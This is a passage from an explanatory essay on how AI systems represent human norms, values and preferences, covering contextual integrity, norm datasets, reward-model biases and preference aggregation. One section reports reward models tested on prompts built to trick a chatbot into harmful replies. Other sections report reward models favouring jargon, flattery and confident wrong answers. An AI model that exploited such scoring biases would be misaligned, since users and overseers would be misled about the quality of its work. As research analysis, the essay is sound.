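| **Honesty** | Don't help anyone to mislead him about his illness | Decline to write a false account of a scan, and offer a gentle but true one |

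Before including the custom of leaving the news to the doctor in this table, the team has to ask what purpose it serves, because the fact that families follow it isn't reason enough. If doctors can answer the father's next question and relatives can't, the custom serves accuracy, and the chatbot might offer to arrange a conversation with the doctor. If it mainly lets consultants put off an awkward visit, the team has little reason to build it into the software.

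*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) argues that designers need values to identify good norms, because powerful people can abuse norms, which it defines as a culture's ideas of acceptable group conduct. Politicians, for example, can make total transparency a norm so that they can watch citizens. This makes the choice of values more important, since an error there affects all the norms and requirements derived from them. A team that chose "keeping relatives on the app" as its top value could derive norms and requirements from it just as neatly.

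### Privacy and the flow of information

The idea that privacy means sending information only where people would find it appropriate comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In this theory, appropriateness depends on the norms of the setting the information came from. Her later work describes any flow of information by who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is and the terms on which it is shared.

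A change in one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. It is acceptable for the daughter to tell a ward nurse that her father has stopped eating. If the nurse repeats this to the father's employer, the fact and its subject are the same, but the recipient is wrong. If the father told his daughter in confidence, the terms are different, and she may need his permission even to tell the nurse. The chatbot adds a recipient that older norms do not cover, since the company that runs it may store what the daughter types. To decide whether that is acceptable, the hospital has to judge whether the company is more like a nurse, a records system or a stranger.

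A theory that starts from existing norms has to deal with bad ones. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, but she allows a new practice to override them if it better serves the values and purposes of the setting. For example, some hospitals may once have told a husband his wife's diagnosis before telling her. This would have matched what people expected, but a critic could say it defeated one of medicine's purposes, which is to help the patient.

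### Obligations, permissions and prohibitions

In mathematics the norm of a vector is its length, a sense that appears in machine-learning papers and has nothing to do with rules. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, use "norm" for an explicit rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action. They often draw on deontic logic, which Georg Henrik von Wright developed in 1951. In its standard form, obligation (O) is enough to define prohibition (F) and permission (P):

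F(*a*) = O(not *a*)

P(*a*) = not O(not *a*)

An action is forbidden when there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted when there is no such obligation. A hospital might oblige a program to alert the doctor on call, permit it to read the staff rota and forbid it to send a diagnosis outside the hospital.

The hospital could enforce the prohibition by blocking every outside message. It could instead record or penalise violations without preventing them, so the program could still send the diagnosis to an ambulance crew in an emergency. Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen, in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (2006), reserve the term "normative multiagent system" for systems whose agents can decide whether to follow the norms.

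*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies a similar approach to a network of body sensors. It separates functional goals, which cover what the system does, from normative goals, which cover ethical and social properties. One of its examples is a structured specification of a patient's consent concerning vital signs. A program could use such a specification to check whether the patient pressed "agree", but not whether he understood what he was agreeing to.

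Norms of this kind record what somebody has decided a system should do. They don't show that anyone behaves that way or approves of it. Whether they are justified depends on the designer's reasons, which the logic leaves out.

### Rules of thumb from crowdworkers

Other researchers collect norms from people. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Maxwell Forbes, Jena Hwang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write rules of thumb about everyday situations, many of them taken from online forums and an advice column. The collection has about 292,000 rules, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Workers also labelled rules for features such as how many people would probably agree and how much social pressure there is to comply. (Researchers later used the collection in training Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts.)

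Social Chemistry 101 therefore records approval and disapproval, and guesses about how widely others share them. These guesses resemble Bicchieri's normative expectations and could be wrong in the same way as the landlords' estimates. If most workers believed that other people wanted relatives to keep quiet, the collection could show strong support for a rule that few of the workers privately favoured.

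*NormBank* (2023), by Caleb Ziems, Jane Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, ties about 155,000 norms to particular settings and roles, and sorts behaviour into expected, okay and unexpected. For example, breaking bad news might be expected of a consultant in a private room but unexpected of a visitor in a corridor. This captures much more of the context than a general rule does. But "expected" can mean that people usually do something or that they ought to do it, two beliefs that Bicchieri separates. If whispering on a ward at night is labelled "expected", a reader can't tell from the label which meaning the annotator had in mind, or whether whispering is justified.

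*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a system isn't aligned with human norms just because it contains a textual or formal representation of what they require. A chatbot could state the ward's custom correctly when asked, yet ignore it when answering the daughter.

Joel Leibo and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, give norms a larger role in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They propose that people often choose what to do by completing a pattern, in effect answering what a person like them does in a situation like this one. People learn which patterns are appropriate from others' approval and disapproval. Bicchieri similarly describes people following norms automatically, as default rules that something in the situation brings to mind. The theory suits language models, which also learn to continue patterns, and helps explain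 why a joke that works in a comedy app would be wrong on a cancer ward.

Leibo and colleagues explain how behaviour comes to count as appropriate within a group, so their theory concerns conduct and the approval that shapes it. They don't try to show that what a group finds appropriate is justified. Someone raised where families marry off young girls would also learn to treat that practice as appropriate.

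### What an agent may disclose

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines contextual integrity with the machine-learning practice of comparing two outputs. It studies agents, which are language models that can search someone's email, calendar and files and then act for that person. Suppose the daughter asks an agent to email her manager to ask for a week's leave. The agent finds her father's diagnosis in her messages and includes it, but she may have wanted her manager to know only that there was a family emergency.

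The researchers had language models invent the scenarios, starting from randomly chosen first names. They kept those in which a test agent leaked sensitive information, then had three models propose final messages and judge one another's. They kept a pair of messages only if all three models found both sensible and agreed that at least one leaked sensitive information, and at least two models preferred the same message. The dataset has 1,350 pairs and 3,516 annotations from 599 people recruited online. Each annotator marked whether each message leaked something sensitive and whether it omitted something the task needed, chose the better message overall, and explained the decision in writing. Annotators then saw a computer-generated list of the information in each message and could revise their answers.

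| Judgement | Agreement between annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Which message is better** | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| **Whether a message leaks** | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| **Whether a message omits something needed** | 75.8% | 0.120 |

The agreement rates are close, but kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Annotators marked only 16.5 per cent of messages as omitting something. Two people who each marked that share at random would agree about 72 per cent of the time, mostly on messages that neither marked, so 75.8 per cent is only slightly better than chance. Annotators also did not see the emails and files the agent had read, which made omissions hard to spot.

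Tamber and colleagues use the annotations to train new agents. A judging model reads what annotators wrote about the two original messages, then compares several new messages in pairs, scoring each pair from −2 to +2. A message's reward is its average score against the others, so a message that scores +2 against one and −1 against another gets 0.5. The researchers report that small agents trained this way matched people's privacy judgements better.

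These labels record whether annotators approved or disapproved of particular disclosures. They don't show what people do with a colleague's medical news, or what the annotators thought others would expect. The selection of pairs also limits the results, because a disclosure that all three models considered harmless could not qualify a pair for the dataset, even if people would find it intrusive.

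Tamber and colleagues make the stronger claim that human judgement partly defines privacy violations as well as labelling them. This is plausible for social norms, which depend on what the people in a group think and expect. But the relevant group is then the people in the setting, such as the daughter's colleagues or her father's family, and a few strangers reading an invented story may not share their norms. The claim is less plausible for what is justified, because the father could still have good reason to object even if every annotator approved of telling the manager about his cancer.

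## The claim that a reward model captures human values

Researchers often describe reward models as a way to align AI with people's values as well as their preferences. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls them "the cornerstone for aligning AI systems with human values and preferences", although its own results give reasons to doubt this. A reader of such a description could take a high reward score as a sign that a hospital chatbot's replies suit the values of patients and their families.

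That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The labels express the raters' preferences.
2. Those preferences express the raters' values.
3. The fitted scores represent the preferences.
4. The raters stand for people at large.

If all four were true, the scores would represent people's held values, but whether people care about the right things would still be an open question.

### Whether labels express raters' preferences

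A label expresses a rater's preference most clearly when she gives her own opinion and one of the outputs is something she wants. Many labels don't meet both conditions. InstructGPT's raters, for example, had to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, even if they cared more about truthfulness. When a language model supplies the labels, they don't record any rater's choice.

Raters for a single dataset can also follow different instructions. For half of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. If a user asks how to open a locked car, raters could prefer a step-by-step answer when judging helpfulness and reject it when judging harm. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls information like the rater's instructions "hidden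 context", because it affects the labels but the reward model never receives it. The rater's identity is usually hidden context too.

Some preferences are conditional. One person quoted in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* wanted an AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". She could choose the more formal of two replies, but her label would not include the exception.

### Whether preferences express raters' values

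Suppose two raters both choose the warm reply A over the candid reply B. Their reasons could be opposite.

| | Why she chooses A over B | Her choice between A and a reply that offers a meeting with the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater** | The father should hear the truth, and his doctor can tell it most accurately | The meeting |
| **Second rater** | The father is better off never knowing | A |

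Both raters produce the same label, so a reward model fitted to it can't distinguish them. The extra comparison in the last column would show that they disagree, but somebody would have to think to include it. Even then, a single reward model would combine their labels into one score for each reply.

People who share a value can also make opposite choices. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), 21 people described how a simulated farm worker would behave respectfully on a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner. Another nine judged the ethics of self-driving cars. Their definitions varied widely. One person might think a respectful worker stays out of other people's orchards, while another might want the worker to go in and pick up the litter. If researchers saw only which behaviour each person chose, they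 could wrongly conclude that one of the two didn't value respect.

People can even choose against their own values when they are missing a fact. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale) checked 50 conversations between people and language models. Twelve of the responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. These users may have cared about accuracy and not noticed the errors, much as the man in Friedman's example wants wine and doesn't know about the cyanide. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show how labels from people who value truth could teach a model to write falsehoods.

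### The same labels with different starting models

Engineers usually make a reward model by retraining a language model to produce scores. If the scores represented only the raters' preferences, two reward models trained on the same labels should give similar scores, even if they started from different language models.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for something good, such as the greatest thing ever in one word, and half for something bad, such as the worst thing ever. For each prompt, they used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They then compared the ranks of words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such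 as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for something bad. The differences were medium-sized, at around 0.4 standard deviations. Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring answers, by an average of 3.67 to 2.33. The Gemma-based models' top ten had an average of five communion words and no agency words.

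The ten models differed in more than their starting points, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, using the same labels and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. The labels clearly had an effect, because the Gemma-based model came to score words such as "choice" higher and the Llama-based model came to score words such as "families" higher. But the labels were identical, so they can't explain the gap that remained. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the original language models, which assigned higher probabilities to the same kinds of words before any preference training.

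More training data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but in runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to reduce it substantially. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the starting model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

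One-word answers allow a complete search of the vocabulary, but they are a narrow test. Few people ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever, and raters have probably compared very few answers of that kind. A reward model has to extrapolate from its labels, and the starting model's tendencies may matter most where those labels offer little guidance. The daughter's question needs several sentences, and a high score for "love" doesn't show how the same model would score replies A and B. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer answers produced similar patterns, but they call that evidence preliminary. Their experiments establish that something besides the raters' preferences affects the scores, but not how large the effect is in ordinary conversations.

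### Lists, jargon and length

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on full replies, looking at five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite it again without the exaggeration. The two versions were meant to differ in little else. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

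The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. For the reward models, conflict was most common with jargon and vagueness, at over 50 per cent, which is about what random choice would produce. It was least common with lists, at about 15 per cent. The models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people usually preferred the list too. The models chose longer versions only 60.1 per cent of the time, yet they disagreed with people much more about length than about lists. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not enough to show that a reward model has misrepresented its raters.

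Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these tendencies in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model could learn from this slight imbalance to score jargon higher, even if raters had chosen those responses because they were more accurate. The models turned weak patterns in the data into much stronger ones. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

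The researchers designed the pairs to expose these five tendencies, so the 39.4 per cent figure isn't an error rate for ordinary use. People also disagree with one another, as InstructGPT's raters did in about 27 per cent of comparisons, so even a reward model that perfectly matched one careful person would conflict with others fairly often. But ordinary disagreement can't explain why the models differed from people so much more over jargon than over lists.

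Newer reward models have some of the same problems and at least one new one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics questions to test five reward models, including the leader on a public benchmark. They paired a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer or a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and penalised long answers, so they chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. All five gave higher scores to a wrong answer stated directly than to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure".

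### How comparisons from many raters become one ranking

Even a reward model with none of these faults has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard method, which fits scores with the Bradley-Terry model, combines them using a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that raters compare every pair of options equally often, and that the reward model can assign any score to any option.

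Suppose the hospital's raters compare replies A, B and C, where C suggests asking the father how much he wants to know. Sixty per cent rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Each entry in the table is the share of raters who prefer the reply on the left to the one at the top.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
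| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total, although 60 per cent of the raters prefer A to both of the others.

Training adjusts the scores until the win shares the formula predicts for each reply add up to its actual total. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as the totals. In this example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

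| Comparison | Share of raters | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 60% | 42% |
| **A over C** | 60% | 78% |
| **B over C** | 100% | 82% |

The formula can't reproduce all three shares at once. It gets A's total right, since 0.42 and 0.78 add up to 1.2, but it wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A.

Including C changes the result, even though nobody ranked it first. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. With C included, B overtakes A because everyone prefers B to C, whereas only 60 per cent prefer A to C. The hospital's chatbot could therefore learn to give reply B instead of A because the language model happened to generate C when the engineers were collecting outputs. The result also depends on which pairs raters compare. If they had compared A with B and A with C, but never B with C, A would have had the highest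 score.

Someone looking for a compromise could defend B as the winner, because every rater puts it first or second, while 40 per cent put A last. Someone who thinks a majority should get its first choice could defend A. This is a disagreement about fairness, and engineers who use the standard method have taken a side, whether they meant to or not. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine-learning systems combine people's preferences like this "without explicit normative scrutiny".

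The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with a total of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. Contractors paid by the hour probably have little reason to do this. But families or campaigners who knew how the hospital would use their answers might try it, and their labels would then no longer match their preferences.

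Comparisons don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. Suppose the information is worth 20 points to each of the 20 per cent who need it and minus one point to each of the other 80 per cent. Including it has an average benefit of 3.2 points, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In this example, the comparisons would be the same if the information were worth only two points to each student who needs it, even though the average would then be minus 0.4 points.

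They also warn that always giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since some people feel strongly about harmful things. A developer who wanted strength of feeling to count would have to measure it some other way and decide how much it should matter.

### Whether the raters stand for people at large

Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT's raters were never meant to represent humanity. Ghate and colleagues measured the leanings that reward models have even when they are not given anyone's preferences to follow. They built 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of answers to the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and brief or wordy. A language model then wrote pairs of replies to 24 questions so that one reply suited a given user's values or style better than the other. The researchers tested two trained reward models and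 four general language models acting as judges.

When given no information about the user, the models tended to choose replies that fitted secular views, such as that God is not important in life and that national pride matters little. They also leaned moderately towards self-expression, the survey analysts' term for putting quality of life above economic and physical security. Ghate and colleagues classified roughly 94,000 survey respondents. The models' leanings were closer to those of the 29 per cent who combined secular values with self-expression than to those of the largest group, the 41 per cent who combined traditional values with an emphasis on security.

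The researchers then described the user to the models. With a full profile, including about 200 statements of the user's values, the best model chose the right reply less than 75 per cent of the time. With only the relevant facts, accuracy was above 99 per cent. The second figure is so high partly because the researchers had kept only conversations in which a capable model chose perfectly when given those facts. The results still show that the replies contained enough information and that the models had trouble finding what mattered in a long description. When one reply suited the user's values and the other suited the user's preferred style, the models usually chose the one that suited the style, unless the prompt set a priority. A religious daughter who likes a warm tone could get a warm reply that ignores her faith.

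All of these users were synthetic. A rule based on survey answers, not a person, determined which reply was "right", and real people sometimes like a reply that conflicts with their survey answers. The study measures how well models apply a description of someone's values. A reward model that adapts to its users needs this skill, but the study doesn't test whether those users would be satisfied.

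Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. Respondents imagined instructing an AI and described in their own words, in two to five sentences, how it should and shouldn't behave. One researcher sorted all the answers using a list of values adapted from Schwartz's theory, with a few additions such as human likeness.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. The people who asked for it also meant different things by it. Many just wanted "facts". Others wanted an AI to set out all sides and let readers decide, to rely on reputable sources and expert consensus, or to state unpopular truths even if they offended people. These requests can conflict. A reply about a disputed medical treatment could follow the experts, give both sides equal space, or defend a view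 that most doctors reject, and each would satisfy some of the people who asked for truthfulness. A reward model that gave each reply a single score would have to favour one of these meanings or a mixture of them.

Other requests conflicted with each other. Of the 15 per cent of respondents who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent against. Requests also seemed to depend on who was asked. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness, and people with graduate degrees were more likely to ask for truthfulness. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, but they suggest that a company could change what its reward model learns by hiring different raters.

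The percentages are approximate. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.49. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe this as moderate, and say the coders held stable but different interpretations of some categories, including helpfulness and friendship. The answers averaged 40 words and recorded what came to mind first, so people who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The sample was more varied than most in alignment research, but few participants came from the Global South, and all of them could write in English.

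The study shows that recruiting a representative group of raters would solve only part of the problem. Such a group would include people who want an AI to seem human and people who find that creepy, and someone would still have to decide what the model should do. The study did not test a reward model, so it can't show that one would fail to learn these preferences.

### Shorthand, evidence and better models

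Many engineers who say that a reward model captures human values would accept most of these points. They may use "values" as shorthand for people's judgements of outputs, rather than rules a programmer wrote by hand. The shorthand does little harm among colleagues who know how RLHF works, but it is riskier in a hospital's leaflet for families, who could easily think that somebody had asked people like them what they care about.

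A more substantial defence is that preferences are fallible evidence of values, just as a fever is evidence of infection even though it has other causes. If nearly every rater rejects a reply that mocks the daughter, the best explanation is that they care about kindness, or at least think that a chatbot should be kind. This is a good reason to collect preferences. The choice between A and B is weaker evidence because several different concerns could explain it, and collecting more identical comparisons would not separate them.

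Developers can also improve the evidence by asking people for their reasons. Blair and colleagues built a system that shows a person several examples of behaviour and asks her to explain whether each one is respectful. A language model then infers which features she is probably relying on and suggests others she could consider. For example, it might list staying in the worker's own orchard as a feshe seems to care about, and suggest litter as another. She can revise her answers before the system builds a reward model for her alone. In their studies, these personal models captured people's definitions significantly more accurately than simpler systems. But the studies had only 30 participants and two simulated settings, so it is hard to say how well the method would work for ordinary conversation. The suggestions could also change what a person thinks respect requires, as the nurse in a design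 workshop might change what the daughter wants.

Faults in the scores can be partly corrected. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra examples in which jargon, padding or another unwanted feature had been added to the worse response. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. It fell substantially for jargon and vagueness but rose slightly for lists and flattery. Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and expressed uncertainty by removing the corresponding patterns from a model's internal activity, but the same method did not work well for flattery.

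Other developers replace the single score, for example by fitting one reward model to judgements of helpfulness and another to judgements of harm, then combining the two openly. This keeps a distinction that is lost when the judgements are pooled, but it works only if the dataset records which question each rater was answering. Someone also has to choose how much each score counts. If two replies are on a par, in Chang's sense, there may be no single correct weighting.

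Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which gives each output a range of scores instead of one number. A wide range suggests that hidden context, such as differences between raters, affects how people judge the output. They tested this approach on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. For each prompt, the reward model scored a harmful response and a safe one.

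| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard, trained on helpfulness labels** | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| **Standard, trained on harmlessness labels** | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| **Standard, trained on both** | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| **Distributional, trained on both, using the average score** | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| **Distributional, trained on both, using a very low score from the range** | 13.4% | 66.2% |

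The distributional model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average score. The improvement came from using a score near the bottom of each response's range, which penalises responses that some labels count strongly against. This is sensible for dangerous requests, but on the ward it could penalise both A and B, because some raters object to each. A range of scores can show the hospital that raters disagree, but the hospital would still have to find out what they disagree about and decide what to do.

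The table also shows that, after training on helpfulness labels, the standard model agreed with raters' choices in 72.6 per cent of new comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another at about the same rate, although they were judging different material. This evidence supports the claim that a reward model can predict, imperfectly but better than chance, which of two outputs its raters or people like them would choose under similar instructions. Its predictions are most reliable for outputs like those the raters compared, and they depend partly on the language model it was built from. If reply A scores higher than reply B, the hospital can conclude that raters like its own would probably choose A. It would have to ask the raters whether they would do so out of concern for the father's peace of mind, respect for his doctor or a dislike of long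 answers.

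## The claim that stated preferences answer ethical questions

Suppose the hospital surveys patients and families instead of paid raters, and finds that 70 per cent of them really do prefer reply A, the warm one that leaves out the prognosis. Someone on the project team might then argue as follows:

1. Most of the people we asked prefer that the chatbot give reply A.
2. So the chatbot ought to give reply A.

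Line 1 is a descriptive claim and line 2 is a normative one. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Philosophers now usually treat this as the logical claim that purely descriptive premises don't entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Arthur Prior found trivial exceptions in *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960). For example, if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Nobody could act on that conclusion, so such exceptions don't help the hospital.

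Preferences may still matter to ethics, but Hume's point shows that the team's argument needs another premise to connect what people prefer with what the chatbot ought to do. The premise "A system ought to do whatever most people prefer" would complete the argument, but few people would accept it after imagining a majority that wants to mistreat a minority. Four other premises are more careful and have serious defenders.

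| Premise | What the 70 per cent could support | What else the hospital would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorsement:** what is right is what people endorse | Reply A is right by this community's standards | Answers from members of the community about right and wrong |
| **Welfare:** people are better off when they get what they prefer | Reply A is better for those who prefer it | A measure of how much better, and a reason to put welfare first |
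| **Authority:** a fair vote gives an institution authority to act | The hospital may adopt A, even if B is the better reply | A real vote among the people entitled to decide |
| **Evidence:** many people's considered judgements are evidence about ethics | There is some reason to think that A is right | Informed judgements that people reached independently |

### What a community endorses

Ethical relativists, who identify morality with the codes of actual societies, accept a version of the premise about endorsement. But a society's code is more than its members' answers to one question. A family member who picks reply A may like it better without considering whether it is wrong to withhold the truth from a dying man who asks for it.

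Reformers are a harder problem for the relativist. If slavery was right wherever most people endorsed it, the first abolitionists were wrong until they had persuaded enough of their neighbours. A relativist can answer that abolitionists appealed to principles their society already accepted, such as the equality of souls before God. This is a good answer, but it equates a society's moral code with its deeper principles, so a survey about slavery could have given the wrong result even by the relativist's own standard.

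Some philosophers instead hold that what is right is whatever people would endorse if they knew the facts and reasoned impartially. This standard excludes many prejudices, but the hospital has only surveyed people's actual views.

### Getting what you want and being better off

The economist John Harsanyi gave preferences a central place in ethics. In deciding what is good for a person, he wrote in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He combined this with utilitarianism, so that the best option is the one that satisfies people's preferences most on average:

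W(X) = (u₁(X) + u₂(X) + … + uₙ(X)) / n

Here u₁(X) is the utility of option X for the first person, and *n* is the number of people. The formula requires utilities that an analyst can compare between people, and a 70 per cent majority doesn't provide them.

Harsanyi counted only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no easy way to work out a person's ideal preferences from her actual ones, and that an outsider who decides which preferences count can easily become paternalistic. Excluding malicious preferences also requires a moral judgement that does not come from surveying what people prefer.

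Hausman denies that satisfying preferences is what makes people better off, even after such corrections. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example that helps explain why. You meet a stranger who is seriously ill, and you strongly want her to recover. You never hear of her again, but years later she recovers. Your preference is satisfied, yet your own life seems no better for it. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that preferences are at best evidence of welfare. They are good evidence when people are concerned with their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge them well, as is usually true of someone buying shoes.

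The relatives who prefer reply A are judging what somebody else's father should hear, so their answers are poor evidence of his welfare. His own answer would be better evidence, but the second condition is unusually hard for him to meet, because he can't know everything relevant to whether he wants to hear his prognosis without hearing it. Even if the hospital knew which reply would be better for him, it would need a further reason to put his welfare ahead of, say, his claim to a truthful answer.

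### Preferences that adapt to bad circumstances

The fox in Aesop's fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which change, without the person noticing, because what she wanted is out of reach. He contrasted this with deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic might, which also leaves a person with fewer frustrated wishes.

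Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) describes a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen thought the widows were the more deprived group and had learned not to regard their condition as a complaint. A programme that helped whoever expressed the most dissatisfaction would have favoured the men. The survey asked about health, not preferences, but the same resignation could affect what people say they want.

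Martha Nussbaum went further in *Women and Human Development* (2000), arguing that governments should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as being able to live in good health and take part in political life, whether or not everyone asks for them. Her examples include Indian women who had no clean water and did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government campaign taught them otherwise.

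Critics reply that outsiders can use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss anyone whose choices they dislike. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan discussed women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veil and live in seclusion. Many complained about the restrictions but also saw advantages in the arrangement, including status. They were making a reasoned choice among poor options, which is different from being unable to imagine another life. Elizabeth Barnes raised a related worry in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Disabled people often report being satisfied with their lives, and a theorist who assumes that disability is bad for them can wrongly treat these reports as products of adaptation.

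Serene Khader tried to keep the idea while avoiding this disrespect. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she defends a working description of adaptive preferences as those that are incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for that flourishing, and that the person would probably change under better conditions and after reflection. Khader concludes that outsiders should discuss such preferences with the people who have them, not simply overrule them. Her approach still requires an account of flourishing, which can't come from counting preferences.

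A dying father might say that he doesn't need to know, because the doctors know best. He may have thought about it and decided to spend his last weeks on other things, or he may have learned over forty years that doctors don't answer his questions. He would say the same thing in either case. A nurse could offer him a real conversation and accept his answer if he refuses, which gives him a better choice without assuming that his first answer was a mistake.

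### Consumers and citizens

People can also want one thing for themselves and judge that society should do another. Mark Sagoff illustrated this in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981) with a plan by Disney to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wilderness in California. Few of his students had visited the wilderness or intended to, and many more said they would visit the resort. Yet almost all of them opposed building it. They would have enjoyed the resort as consumers but judged, as citizens, that building it was wrong.

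Economists often value such places by asking people how much they would pay to preserve them. Sagoff argued that this is a category mistake, because it treats a judgement about what the country should do as another want. A judgement needs reasons, and its merit doesn't depend on how much anyone would pay for it. A court, for example, doesn't decide whether a defendant is guilty by asking jurors how much they would pay for a conviction.

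Economists answer that willingness to pay can include more than a consumer's enjoyment. John Krutilla argued in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967) that people may value the existence of a wilderness they will never visit. Officials also can't spend the same money on two wildernesses, or on a wilderness and a hospital, so they make trade-offs whether or not they state a price. In 1993 a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could give courts a useful starting point for assessing environmental damage. It recommended asking people how they would vote on a programme that would cost them a stated amount, which is closer to a citizen's question.

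The point about trade-offs is strong, but answers to these surveys can't always be read as prices. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have been expressing support for protecting birds, much as Sagoff would expect, although defenders of the method blamed the survey's design. Officials can still use such answers to gauge public support, but they can't treat the amounts as measures of how much each person would benefit.

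### Votes and considered judgements

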